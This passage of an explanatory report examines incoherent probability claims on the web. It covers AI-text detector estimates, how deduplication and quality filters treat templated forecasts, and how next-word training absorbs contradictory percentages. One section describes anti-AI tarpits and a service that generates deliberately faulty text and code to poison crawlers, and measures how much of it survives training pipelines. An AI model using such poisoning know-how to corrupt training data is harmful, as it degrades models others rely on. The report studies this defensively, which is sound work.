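These figures depend on programs that guess whether a model wrote a text, and such programs make mistakes in both directions. Suppose a detector flags a fraction *s* of the pages that contain AI text and wrongly flags a fraction *e* of the human ones. If the true share of AI pages is *p*, the share it flags is

$$f = p\,s + (1-p)\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

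Visokay and colleagues' main detector was Open Pangram, a free model trained to recognize AI text. On English-only pages its false alarm rate was 4.5%, and in tests it caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English text. If it flagged 25% of a set of English pages, the formula would give a true share of about 30%. The real analysis applies the same principle in a larger statistical model, which estimates error rates and AI shares together, lets the error rates differ between kinds of pages, and weights each kind properly in the total.

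To find *e*, they ran the detectors on 30 crawls from before 2022, when the web had very little AI text, and counted every flag as a mistake. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old pages that mixed English with another language. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged, so those 1,593 were almost certainly false alarms.

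Finding *s* is harder because nobody has a labeled collection of AI pages from the live web. Visokay and colleagues instead used test collections where the origin of each text is known. They left out one collection because it overlapped with Open Pangram's training data, which would have inflated the detector's score. The remaining tests gave a reasonable figure for English. In other languages, Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text, in tests that used models from around 2023.

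A second detector, Binoculars, checks how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. Visokay and colleagues used it on pages containing English, but in their fitted model it flagged AI pages barely more often than human ones, so the estimate rests mostly on Open Pangram. Their narrow 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4% depends on the test results carrying over to real web pages.

### Why another estimate is so much lower

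Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, also used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, and found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Pew did not correct for detector errors, but this can explain only a small part of the difference. Its false alarm rate on old pages was about 1%, so if its detector also caught 72.5% of AI pages, the corrected figure would be about 13%.

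The choice of pages probably matters more. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length, whereas Visokay and colleagues excluded the 42% of pages with little or no main text. Counting all of those as human lowers their AI share for English-only pages from 32.8% to about 19%, and a detector that misses more than a quarter of AI text would flag about 14%. This rough calculation brings the two results much closer together.

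Both studies rank domains in the same order, with .com highest and .edu and .gov lowest. Pew also found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a usable date, so the dated pages may not be typical, but the share is clearly higher in new text than in the web as a whole.

### Sites that consist mostly of generated text

*DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) looked for sites where language models produce most of the text with little human input, rather than individual pages with some AI editing. It ran the Binoculars detector on 15 pages from each site and classified the site by the spread of scores. This method is much more reliable than judging single pages, and it wrongly flagged only about one in 800 test sites from 2014.

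Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from January to July 2026, 20.9% were mostly machine-generated, compared with 2.0% of those from late 2022. He and colleagues treat the recent figure as a lower bound because Binoculars often misses text from newer models. When they built test sites with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the method detected none of them. The same weakness may explain why Binoculars added so little to Visokay and colleagues' estimate.

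He and colleagues also found a clear financial motive, such as selling a service or showing advertisements, at 79.6% of the mostly generated sites and 59.9% of the others. One group of 18 sites shared a single advertising account and had together published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author. Another group of 32 sites carried no advertisements and linked to sites in a network that sells links to improve search rankings.

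Some site owners evidently don't read what they publish. On one site, every car-maintenance guide began with a stray piece of formatting code, almost certainly left over from a model's output. An owner who misses that would probably also miss a set of forecasts whose probabilities add up to 125%.

### AI text is not necessarily incoherent

None of these percentages estimates how much probability language is incoherent. Visokay and colleagues count any page with AI-edited text, including a careful article that a person wrote and then asked a model to correct for grammar. There's no obvious reason why that edit would make the article's probabilities contradict each other more than they did in the draft. The models discussed in the previous section also generally put words such as "unlikely" and "almost certain" in the same order as people do.

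Fully generated forecasts are harder to check. A model asked to preview a football match may well produce three percentages that add up to 100 without calculating any of them. The page would pass every arithmetical test, and the problem might only appear if the site generated the preview again and published different numbers under the same name.

A lot of incoherent text may also come from much simpler programs. The random snow forecasts described earlier need only a template and a few lines of code, and people could have published pages like that long before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' method would count those older pages as human-written, because it measures false alarms on pages from that period. The 24% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of pages with incoherent probability claims.

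The study by He and colleagues would miss many template pages for another reason. They kept only English pages with enough continuous prose and dropped any page that shared more than half its content with others on the same site. About 21% of the collected pages remained. These filters make sense for detecting AI prose, but they would almost certainly remove a page that differs from its neighbors only in a town's name and a percentage.

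### Where empty claims might be common

Incoherent probability language is probably most common on pages that mass-produce forecasts, such as automatically generated betting previews, odds tables and stock predictions. Articles reworded with synonyms may also contain it, because a careless swap can change a probability. Poor machine translation could do the same. Another possible source is the nonsense that some site owners serve to unwelcome crawlers.

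These are guesses about where to search, because none of the studies above measures how common betting previews, stock forecasts or synonym-swapped articles are, or how often their probabilities conflict. He and colleagues cite earlier work which found that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated, but this doesn't show that the translations garble probabilities. The clusters of advertising sites in their paper show that people publish generated text in bulk for money, but the subjects named, such as recipes, jewelry and lifestyle, don't call for many forecasts.

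### How to count incoherent probability claims

The studies don't count incoherent probability claims either, but their methods could be adapted to do it.

The sample could follow Visokay and colleagues' design, with separate draws from central and obscure domains and weights to restore their true proportions. It would have to keep short pages, since a snow forecast may be a single sentence, and near-duplicates, which are the best evidence that a template's numbers are arbitrary. It would also need a different way of choosing pages within a site. If a site has 10,000 pages that form 5,000 contradictory pairs, a random sample of 15 pages has only about a 1% chance of including both halves of at least one pair. It would be better to pick sites at random and then search each one for pages with similar wording.

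To extract probability claims from web text, a simple search would first find percentages, odds and verbal probabilities. A second step would remove code and phrases like "100% organic", and would have to recognize negation because people write things like "not 100% sure". Each remaining claim would become a record of the event, probability, source, forecast date and any condition attached. Conditions matter because "Rovers have a 60% chance of promotion if they keep their striker" doesn't conflict with "Rovers have a 45% chance of promotion". A language model could fill in these records, and people could check a sample.

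Two records are comparable only if they concern the same event and come from the same source at the same time. A weather site that gives Saturday a 70% chance of rain on Monday and a 40% chance on Tuesday has updated its forecast. For a list of possible winners, the program also needs information on whether more than one can win.

**Checking consistency.** The program would check that probabilities add up as coherence requires, and that two events together are never rated more likely than either one alone:

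$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

These checks need some tolerance for rounding. Rounding to the nearest whole percent can shift each figure by up to half a point, so three figures can total 101% without any mistake. The peaks in the Pile suggest that writers often round to the nearest 5%, in which case three figures can be off by up to 7.5 points in total.

A check for incoherent probabilities has to allow for the profit margin in bookmakers' odds. Decimal odds of 1.90 on each player in a tennis match, meaning that a winning £1 bet returns £1.90, convert to 52.6% each and 105.3% together. Words need an even wider tolerance, because the usual meanings of "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%. It would be safest to flag only obvious conflicts, such as one source calling the same event "almost certain" and "unlikely" on the same day.

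An arithmetic check won't reveal the problem with a claim like "85% probability of momentum". To test such a claim, two readers could separately write down what would show it to be true or false. If neither can think of anything, or their answers are unrelated, the claim probably doesn't refer to a definite event.

Randomly generated probabilities are easier to detect when the same page appears in several crawls. If a page lists a 47% chance of snow in Ashby on 4 May in the June crawl and a 12% chance in the July crawl, the change can't be a revised forecast, because the date had passed before either crawl. The share of multiples of 5 is a weaker clue. They make up 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100, so random draws should land on them about a fifth of the time, and human writers use them far more often. But real weather models also produce figures like 47%, so this clue could only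 help decide which sites to check more closely.

**Auditing by hand.** If incoherent claims are rare, most of the pages flagged by even a good program will be false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 pages in a million are incoherent, and that the program catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 800 incoherent pages and 9,990 harmless ones, a total almost eleven times the true number of incoherent pages.

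The correction formula for AI detectors would work here only if the false alarm rate were known very precisely. In this example, the true share is 0.1% and the true false alarm rate is 1%. If researchers assumed a rate of 0.9%, they would estimate the share at 0.23%, and if they assumed 1.1%, they would get a negative number. Visokay and colleagues could measure false alarms on millions of pages from before 2022, but the web has never been free of incoherent probabilities, so people would have to read the flagged pages. A random 1,000 of them would contain about 74 real cases, enough for a usable estimate.

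Readers would be unlikely to find the 200 incoherent pages the program missed among roughly 989,000 unflagged ones. A better way to measure misses is to plant pages with known contradictions in the sample and count how many the program catches, much as Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on texts of known origin. The planted pages would have to resemble real ones, or the program could catch most of them and still miss most of the contradictions on the web.

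The result should be reported per million words as well as per page, since models train on text rather than pages. It would also help to give the figure with and without the largest sites, because a single owner with 290,000 posts could account for most of the total, and a corpus might include all of those posts or none.

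## Do filtering and deduplication remove pages of meaningless probability claims?

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training on it, which presumably removes much of the incoherent probability language. The standard steps check a page's layout, language, style and overlap with other pages, but not whether its probability claims are consistent with each other. A page of meaningless percentages can therefore get through if it looks enough like ordinary writing.

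### The steps of a typical pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the number of documents left after each step. The team started from 104 crawls.

| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After checks on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion |
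| After removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of long repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Web pages in the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

Only about one document in 80 reached training. The share of distinct pages was higher, since crawlers save many pages again and again.

Other developers use much the same steps, sometimes in a different order. The last column of the next table is a judgment about how each step would probably affect a page full of meaningless percentages.

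| Step | What it examines | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Layout, to separate the main text from menus and advertisements | May lose odds tables, or keep the figures without their labels |
| Language identification | Which language the words resemble | None, if the page is in the right language |
| Rule-based quality checks | Length, punctuation, symbols, repetition | Removes very short pages and tables of figures, but not fluent articles |
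| Near-duplicate removal | Word sequences shared with other pages | Thins out large families of similar pages |
| Learned quality classifier | Resemblance to text the developers consider good | Removes many pages because of their style or subject |

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they chose the filtering rules for FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. They reused rules from two older corpora. To find new ones, they compared statistics such as line length between a higher-quality and a lower-quality set of pages, then tested 16 candidate rules by training small models on the filtered text. They kept three, which remove pages where few lines end in punctuation, much of the text is in repeated lines, or most lines are very short.

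Penedo and colleagues based each of these choices on how accurately the small models answered benchmark questions about common sense and school subjects. They trained more than 70 of these models and didn't measure calibration in any of them, so they would have dropped a rule that improved only calibration.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Near-duplicate removal is the only step that compares pages with one another, so it is the only one that might deal with contradictions between them. However, it compares the pages' wording rather than their claims.

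The usual method is MinHash. It first breaks each page into all its overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two pages with sets of sequences *A* and *B* is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together:

$$s = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Calculating *s* for every pair isn't practical, because a billion pages form about 500 quadrillion pairs. MinHash estimates it with hash functions, which turn each sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number when the sequence with the smallest number in their combined set is on both pages. Every sequence in that set is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the chance that the two pages match is *s*.

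For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions and sorted the results into 14 buckets of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket. All eight agree in a given bucket with probability $s^8$, so the chance that the program matches the pages is

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

This gives 56% for a similarity of 0.70, 77% for 0.75 and 92% for 0.80. Other projects have adopted the same settings, including *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to other languages, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a Turkish language model.

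### A template with changing numbers

Suppose a site publishes 200-word match previews from one template that differ only in their percentages. Each page has 196 five-word sequences, and a percentage in the middle of the text belongs to five of them. If two pages differ in ten percentages, spaced well apart, they share 146 sequences and each has 50 that the other lacks. That makes 246 distinct sequences in total, so their similarity is 146/246, or 0.59. If they differ in only four percentages, they share 176 of 216 sequences, and the similarity is 0.81.

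| Numbers that differ | Words that are the same | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 words | 98% | 0.81 | 95.1% |
| 10 of 200 words | 95% | 0.59 | 19.5% |

MinHash misses about four in five pairs of pages that match in 95% of their words and differ only in ten numbers. The more probabilities a template contains, the less similar its pages are, so deduplication is more likely to miss pages with many probability claims.

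The result for a whole family of pages is much better than these figures suggest. FineWeb's program puts pages A and B in the same cluster if both match page C, even if they don't match each other, and then keeps one page per cluster at random. In a large family, a page joins the main cluster if all eight smallest numbers in some bucket come from the 146 sequences that every page shares. For one hash function, the chance of this is 146/196, so the share of pages that join is about

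$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{146}{196}\right)^8\right)^{14} \approx 0.75$$

About a quarter of the family would therefore remain, rather than four-fifths. This estimate assumes that no two pages have the same number in the same place. But whole percentages often repeat, which creates more matches, so a family of several thousand pages would probably lose most of the remaining quarter too.

The pages most likely to survive filtering and deduplication come from small families or from templates where the changing parts are close together. The snow forecast from the first section, "Chance of snow in Ashby on 4 May: 47%", has nine words and five sequences, all of which contain the town's name. It shares no sequence with the forecast for Oakby, so MinHash can't match the two. A page containing only this sentence would probably be too short to pass the rule-based checks, but the sentence could survive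 in a longer page.

Which pages are removed also depends on how the deduplication program works. After MinHash, *Olmo 3* directly calculates the similarity of every pair within a cluster. If its threshold is close to the 75% that FineWeb aims for, this check would separate the ten-number pages again and keep them. *Olmo 3* also splits the corpus into 32 parts and runs MinHash on each separately, so near-duplicates in different parts would both survive that stage.

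When deduplication does work on pages built from one template, it leaves only one of them. This removes contradictions between pages, but the remaining page still contains arbitrary numbers and any contradictions of its own. FineWeb's method keeps a random page and *Olmo 3*'s keeps the most recently crawled one, so neither favors the page with the best forecast.

### Repeated text in C4

Templates like this are common in real training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four datasets for repeated text. One was C4, a cleaned version of a single Common Crawl snapshot. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word passage about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

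About 3% of the C4 pages were near-duplicates. Most clusters of near-duplicates were pairs, but 280 had more than 5,000 pages and one had 250,933. A lot of this text was computer-generated and identical except for dates or the names of places, businesses and products. Two flight advertisements differed only in the route, the country, the months and the number of weekly flights, which was "roughly 6" in one and "roughly 7" in the other.

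Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. They let each model write without a prompt and measured the share of its tokens that belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.9% for the model trained on the original, 0.19% for the one trained without near-duplicates, and 0.14% for the one trained without exact repeated passages. The models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text about as well as the original model or better.

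Repetition evidently had a large effect on what the models wrote, which supports the earlier suspicion that templates matter more than scattered errors. But this experiment measured copying, so it doesn't show whether the repeated text changed how confident the models were in their answers.

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes MinHash as excellent at finding templated documents, such as licenses that differ only in a few names. This fits the example above, since a license with a few changed names resembles the pair with four changed numbers. Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20 hashes, which separates the two cases even more sharply. With those settings, the chance of a match is 99.9% for a pair with four changed numbers and 1.3% for a pair with ten.

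*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) retested the C4 models and confirmed that deduplication reduces copying. It also suggests that deduplication can't be complete at this scale, partly because "duplicate" has several reasonable definitions.

### More deduplication can leave worse text

Deduplicating more thoroughly can backfire. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 crawls at once, working from the newest to the oldest. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens overall. Models trained on the remaining text were hardly better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

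To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 crawl. They trained another on 171 billion tokens from the text that the program had removed from that crawl, after deduplicating the removed text on its own. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text had more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. This is probably because good pages stay online and appear in crawl after crawl, so the program removes the older copies as duplicates, while junk that appears only once matches nothing and is kept.

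FineWeb deduplicates each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models than deduplicating across all crawls. But if a site regenerates its forecasts every month, this could leave a different version in every crawl. The contradictions that deduplication removes within one crawl would then come back when the crawls are combined.

Penedo and colleagues also tried a method much better suited to removing these templates. It treated every number as 0 and then removed repeated three-line passages across all crawls, so two passages that differed only in their percentages would count as the same. This reduced the 20 trillion tokens to 3.7 trillion. Models trained on the remaining text were worse, so developers who go by benchmark accuracy have a good reason not to use the method. The test didn't measure calibration, and the method removed so much other text that the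 test couldn't have isolated the effect of removing templates.

*FineWeb2* deduplicated each language across all crawls, but recorded how many copies each surviving page originally had and used those counts to decide which pages to repeat in training. A large set of pages built from one template could therefore leave a surviving page with a high count, though the quality filters later in the pipeline might still remove it.

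### What learned classifiers reward

According to *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), most developers have relied on a single quality score from a small classifier since the release of FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a Llama 3 model to rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a small model to predict the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on the subset scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for one trained on FineWeb.

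The rating instructions mention coherent writing, but the rating depends mainly on whether a page would be useful for teaching schoolchildren. The classifier gives higher scores to subjects such as history and education than to business, finance and entertainment. Both automated stock predictions and careful financial forecasts would probably score low because of their subject alone.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. *Olmo 3* takes its good examples from collections of questions, explanations and chatbot dialogues. Ulmer and colleagues found more markers of certainty than of doubt in two of these collections, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Such a classifier may therefore slightly prefer pages that sound confident, though this has not been tested.

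Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyzed what these scores measure. An ideal classifier of this kind gives page *x* the score

$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ are the probabilities of such a page in the good set and in the web crawl. A page scores well if it is typical of the good set and unusual for the web. Changing "70%" to "30%" in the middle of an article would barely affect either probability, so the score would stay nearly the same even if the new number contradicted the rest of the page.

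In experiments with small models, stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on school science questions. Nait Saada and colleagues then tested whether the classifier score measures quality. They reasoned that cleaner text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should predict even dirty text better than a model trained on dirty text. This was mostly true when they made text dirty by scrambling the word order in some documents, but not when they sorted pages by classifier score. They concluded that the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

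They also concluded that such classifiers are useful mainly for removing bad text on a large scale. That text probably includes many pages with incoherent probabilities, since sites that publish arbitrary forecasts often have other faults. Any such pages that remain are likely to be better written.

A few recent pipelines assess content more directly. In *CORTEX*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had several large models score pages on a scale that includes factual accuracy and causal reasoning, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores. *CuraWeb* (2026) includes separate scores for coherence and logicality. Either pipeline might give a lower score to a page with an obvious contradiction, but neither has a specific check for probabilities. Both also score one page at a time, so they can't detect that a site published 62% on one page and 31% on another.

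### Nonsense pages made for crawlers

The closest real test of these filters involves text that some site owners deliberately serve to AI crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines three tools that produce it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain is a service that generates fluent text and computer code that contain deliberate errors. Three of the researchers checked a sample of its output by hand and found defects in about two-thirds of both the text and the code.

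Common Crawl had saved some of this material. In crawls from January to June 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. Another 4,353 came from two sites run by Iocaine's developer. All these documents are a tiny fraction of the billions of pages in a crawl.

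One page also reached FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two 2025 crawls that had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and found one of the 36. The page's sentences are random recombinations of real prose, and one of them pairs "the Red Sox against the Dutch" with the population of Las Vegas. The language filter correctly classified the page as English, with 98.5% confidence.

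To measure survival more precisely, they ran samples of about 1,000 to 2,000 documents through reconstructions of three public text pipelines. The DCLM-baseline corpus depends heavily on a learned classifier.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, built from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, built from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
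| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages that pass the language check | 33.2% | 46.8% | – |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Comparing the generated text with all raw pages is misleading, because the generated text was entirely in English and only 28% of the raw pages were. Among raw pages that passed the language check, a third survived the FineWeb pipeline and almost half survived C4's. By that standard, the filters worked fairly well against the tarpits. C4's filters removed no larger a share of Poison Fountain text than of ordinary English pages, and FineWeb's removed more of it.

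The blogger's tarpit was an exception, with 69% of its documents surviving the FineWeb pipeline and 64% surviving C4's. The sample was only 55 documents, so the true rates could be quite different, but the low survival rates for Nepenthes and Iocaine don't apply to all generated nonsense.

### Form rather than correctness

The reasons for removal are more informative than the rates. Iocaine's pages consist of titles and links, and FineWeb's extraction tool found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages. One rule, which requires most words on a page to contain a letter, caused nearly all the removals of Poison Fountain text. Much of that text imitates technical documentation, which is full of symbols and numbers, and the rule removed genuine documentation even more often. A table of betting odds would probably fail the rule too, whether or not the odds made sense.

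The curation pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Filtering barely reduced the share of audited Poison Fountain code with defects, from 66.5% to 65.2%.

The FineWeb pipeline kept 27 of 158 audited Poison Fountain text documents, and 23 of those 27 (85%) were defective. Before filtering, 70% were defective, but the sample is too small to establish that filtering raised the proportion. The learned classifiers did no better at recognizing errors. DCLM-baseline's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain text high enough to keep, compared with only 11.2% of English pages from the raw crawl, though other steps in that pipeline removed nearly all of the Poison Fountain text.

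Using a language model to check each page for errors may not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.92. The models had particular trouble detecting broken logic, which requires attention to the whole document. Contradictory probabilities in different paragraphs are a similar kind of fault. These weren't the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better, but checking billions of pages with a frontier model would be very expensive.

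The survival rates can't be applied directly to meaningless forecasts. Tarpit pages are obviously strange as writing, while a generated match preview can be grammatical, complete and on a recognizable subject. This makes it more like Poison Fountain text, and a well-written preview without too many figures might survive about as often as other English pages. But Zhang and colleagues tested independently generated pages, and Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request. Deduplication would remove a much larger share of pages that repeat one template across a site.

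## What does next-word prediction learn from contradictory probability claims?

Pages that pass filtering become training examples, and the model must predict each next word in them, whether or not their claims are true. What it learns from a contradictory page depends on how training scores the model's predictions.

### Log loss and the frequencies of text

During training, the loss for each token, called log loss or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

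Suppose a context *x* occurs many times in the corpus, token *y* follows it in a fraction *p*(*y*|*x*) of cases, and the model gives that token a probability of *q*(*y*|*x*). The average loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y|x)\log q(y|x) = -\sum_y p(y|x)\log p(y|x) + \sum_y p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{q(y|x)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every token. So the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

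The two invented pages attribute different forecasts to the same forecasting model, one giving "Rovers to win: 62%" and the other "Rovers to win: 31%". If each version appears equally often, a language model minimizes its average loss, at 0.69, by giving each number a probability of 0.5. Giving 62% a probability of 0.9 and 31% the remaining 0.1 would raise the average loss to 1.20. Splitting the difference by predicting "46%" would be worse still, because neither page contains that number. The language model therefore learns both numbers as competing continuations rather than resolving the contradiction.

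The snow template, which prints a random whole number from 0 to 100, works the same way. The best prediction gives each number a probability of about 1%. A model that predicts this way is perfectly calibrated about what the page will contain but has learned nothing about snow. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes a similar point about trigram models, old programs that predicted each word from the previous two. They are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly produce gibberish.

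This weakens the K2 Team's argument that bad tokens amount to ordinary noise. Noise cancels out when someone estimates a single quantity from many measurements, but a language model learns a whole distribution, so random percentages flatten the distribution instead. How noticeable the flattening is depends on how much weight the model gives to that kind of text.

### The weight of junk in a stated confidence

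A prompt rarely determines what kind of page it comes from. If *s* stands for the kind of source, the corpus frequencies satisfy

$$p(y|x) = \sum_s p(s|x)\,p(y|s,x)$$

The probability that the ideal model gives a continuation is an average of the probabilities that each kind of source would write it, weighted by how probable that source is given the prompt. This includes continuations that state a confidence level, such as "90% sure".

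With only two kinds of text, Bayes' rule gives the weight of junk. Let π be junk's share of the corpus and *L* the number of times likelier the prompt is in junk than in ordinary text:

$$w = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of the corpus is junk with random percentages, that ordinary text always gives 90% confidence on a certain set of questions, and that the model answers them correctly 90% of the time.

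| Prompt | Weight of junk | Average stated confidence | ECE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times likelier in ordinary text | 0.02% | 89.99% | 0.01 |
| Equally likely in both | 1% | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| 50 times likelier in junk | 34% | 76.6% | 13.8 |

The ECE column applies if the model samples its number from the distribution it has learned. A random number from 0 to 100 is 41 points from 90 on average, so the error is 41 points times the weight of junk.

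If the model instead always gave its likeliest number, it would say 90% every time and have no calibration error, because even when junk has 34% of the weight, each random percentage gets only about a third of 1%. A template that printed the same figure on every page would be more dangerous, because that figure would become the likeliest one once junk had more than half the weight. If 1% of the text is junk, this happens when the prompt is more than 99 times likelier to appear in junk than in the rest of the text.

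That is less extreme than it sounds, because the likelihood ratios of independent clues multiply. If junk makes up 1% of the corpus, two such clues that are each 50 times likelier in junk would give it a weight of 96%. A single clue of that strength would give it only 4.8% if junk made up 0.1% of the corpus.

It's also hard to say which prompts are neutral. If pages of automated forecasts contained percentages 50 times as often as ordinary text, a request for a percentage would be evidence that the prompt came from junk text. A carefully worded question about chemistry would be evidence against that, and the two might cancel out.

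### Can models tell kinds of source apart?

The calculation assumes that the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, that the model can recognize the kind of source from the prompt, and that users' prompts resemble passages in the corpus. It also assumes that a model reports confidence in its own answers the same way it continues other people's claims, which is probably the most doubtful assumption.

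How well a model recognizes sources determines where its errors occur. If it couldn't distinguish junk from other text, junk would have a weight of 1% on every prompt, and the error in the example would always be 0.4 points. A model that distinguishes them well has almost no error on ordinary prompts and a large error on prompts that look like junk.

Some evidence comes from experiments that label the source of each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) placed web addresses at the start of training documents, which helped the model group documents by source. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's behavior. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars and found that, when prompts were short, models trained with such labels were worse than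 models trained without them at inferring a document's hidden properties. With longer prompts, they did about equally well. Most corpora don't include labels, but the result suggests that how well a model can identify a source depends on how much text it has.

Recognizing a kind of page is different from learning that its claims are unreliable. *Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether models learn which source is reliable. It fine-tuned them on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other examples in the data agreed with TechNews 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the experiment. At all three rates, the models learned to give TechNews's answer.

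In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether past reliability affects how a model learns from new statements. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. The data also contained definitions linking each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one marking definitions that always agreed with the answers and the other marking definitions that never did.

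The researchers then trained the model on new definitions for new aliases, without any questions. In tests, it made more use of the definitions that began with the reliable string. The effect was small, first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters, and grew with model size. But when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new string than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why.

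In these experiments, models learned how reliable a source was from whether it agreed with the rest of the data. Junk web pages should provide a similar signal, because their random percentages don't agree with anything else. But every statement in the experiments had an explicit label, whereas a model has to recognize a junk page by its wording and layout.

Models also seem to contain some information about source quality after ordinary training. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found internal features in vision-language models that distinguish news outlets such as Reuters from tabloids. It also varied both the outlet and the quality of the sourcing in an article, and found that the outlet influenced the models' credibility judgments about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. It isn't clear where such preferences come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often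 outlets' names appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in public pretraining corpora, and the counts didn't match the models' preferences.

Other experiments give the model a source's reliability as a number, and the results are far from what Bayes' rule implies. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models answered four-option questions after seeing a hint and how often its source was right. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should have no effect. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the hinted option. Both models tested moved substantially toward the hinted answer in both cases. They also moved more at a stated reliability of 1% than at 5%.

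Models differ widely in how much a source's stated reliability affects whether they follow its wrong suggestions. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a wrong suggestion as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%. The rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% for a Gemma model and from 2.6% to 20.3% for a Claude model, but changed little for GPT-5.4.

These are tests of assistants following hints, so they don't directly measure how a base model weighs the possible sources of a prompt. They are still a good reason not to take the table's exact weights literally. Real models probably separate sources less cleanly, which would mean somewhat more damage on ordinary prompts and less on prompts that resemble junk.

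### Why base models are calibrated about meanings

A model that matches token frequencies isn't obviously calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why it might be. Their theory builds on *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which shows that if a predictor is poorly calibrated, a simple adjustment to its outputs would noticeably reduce its loss.

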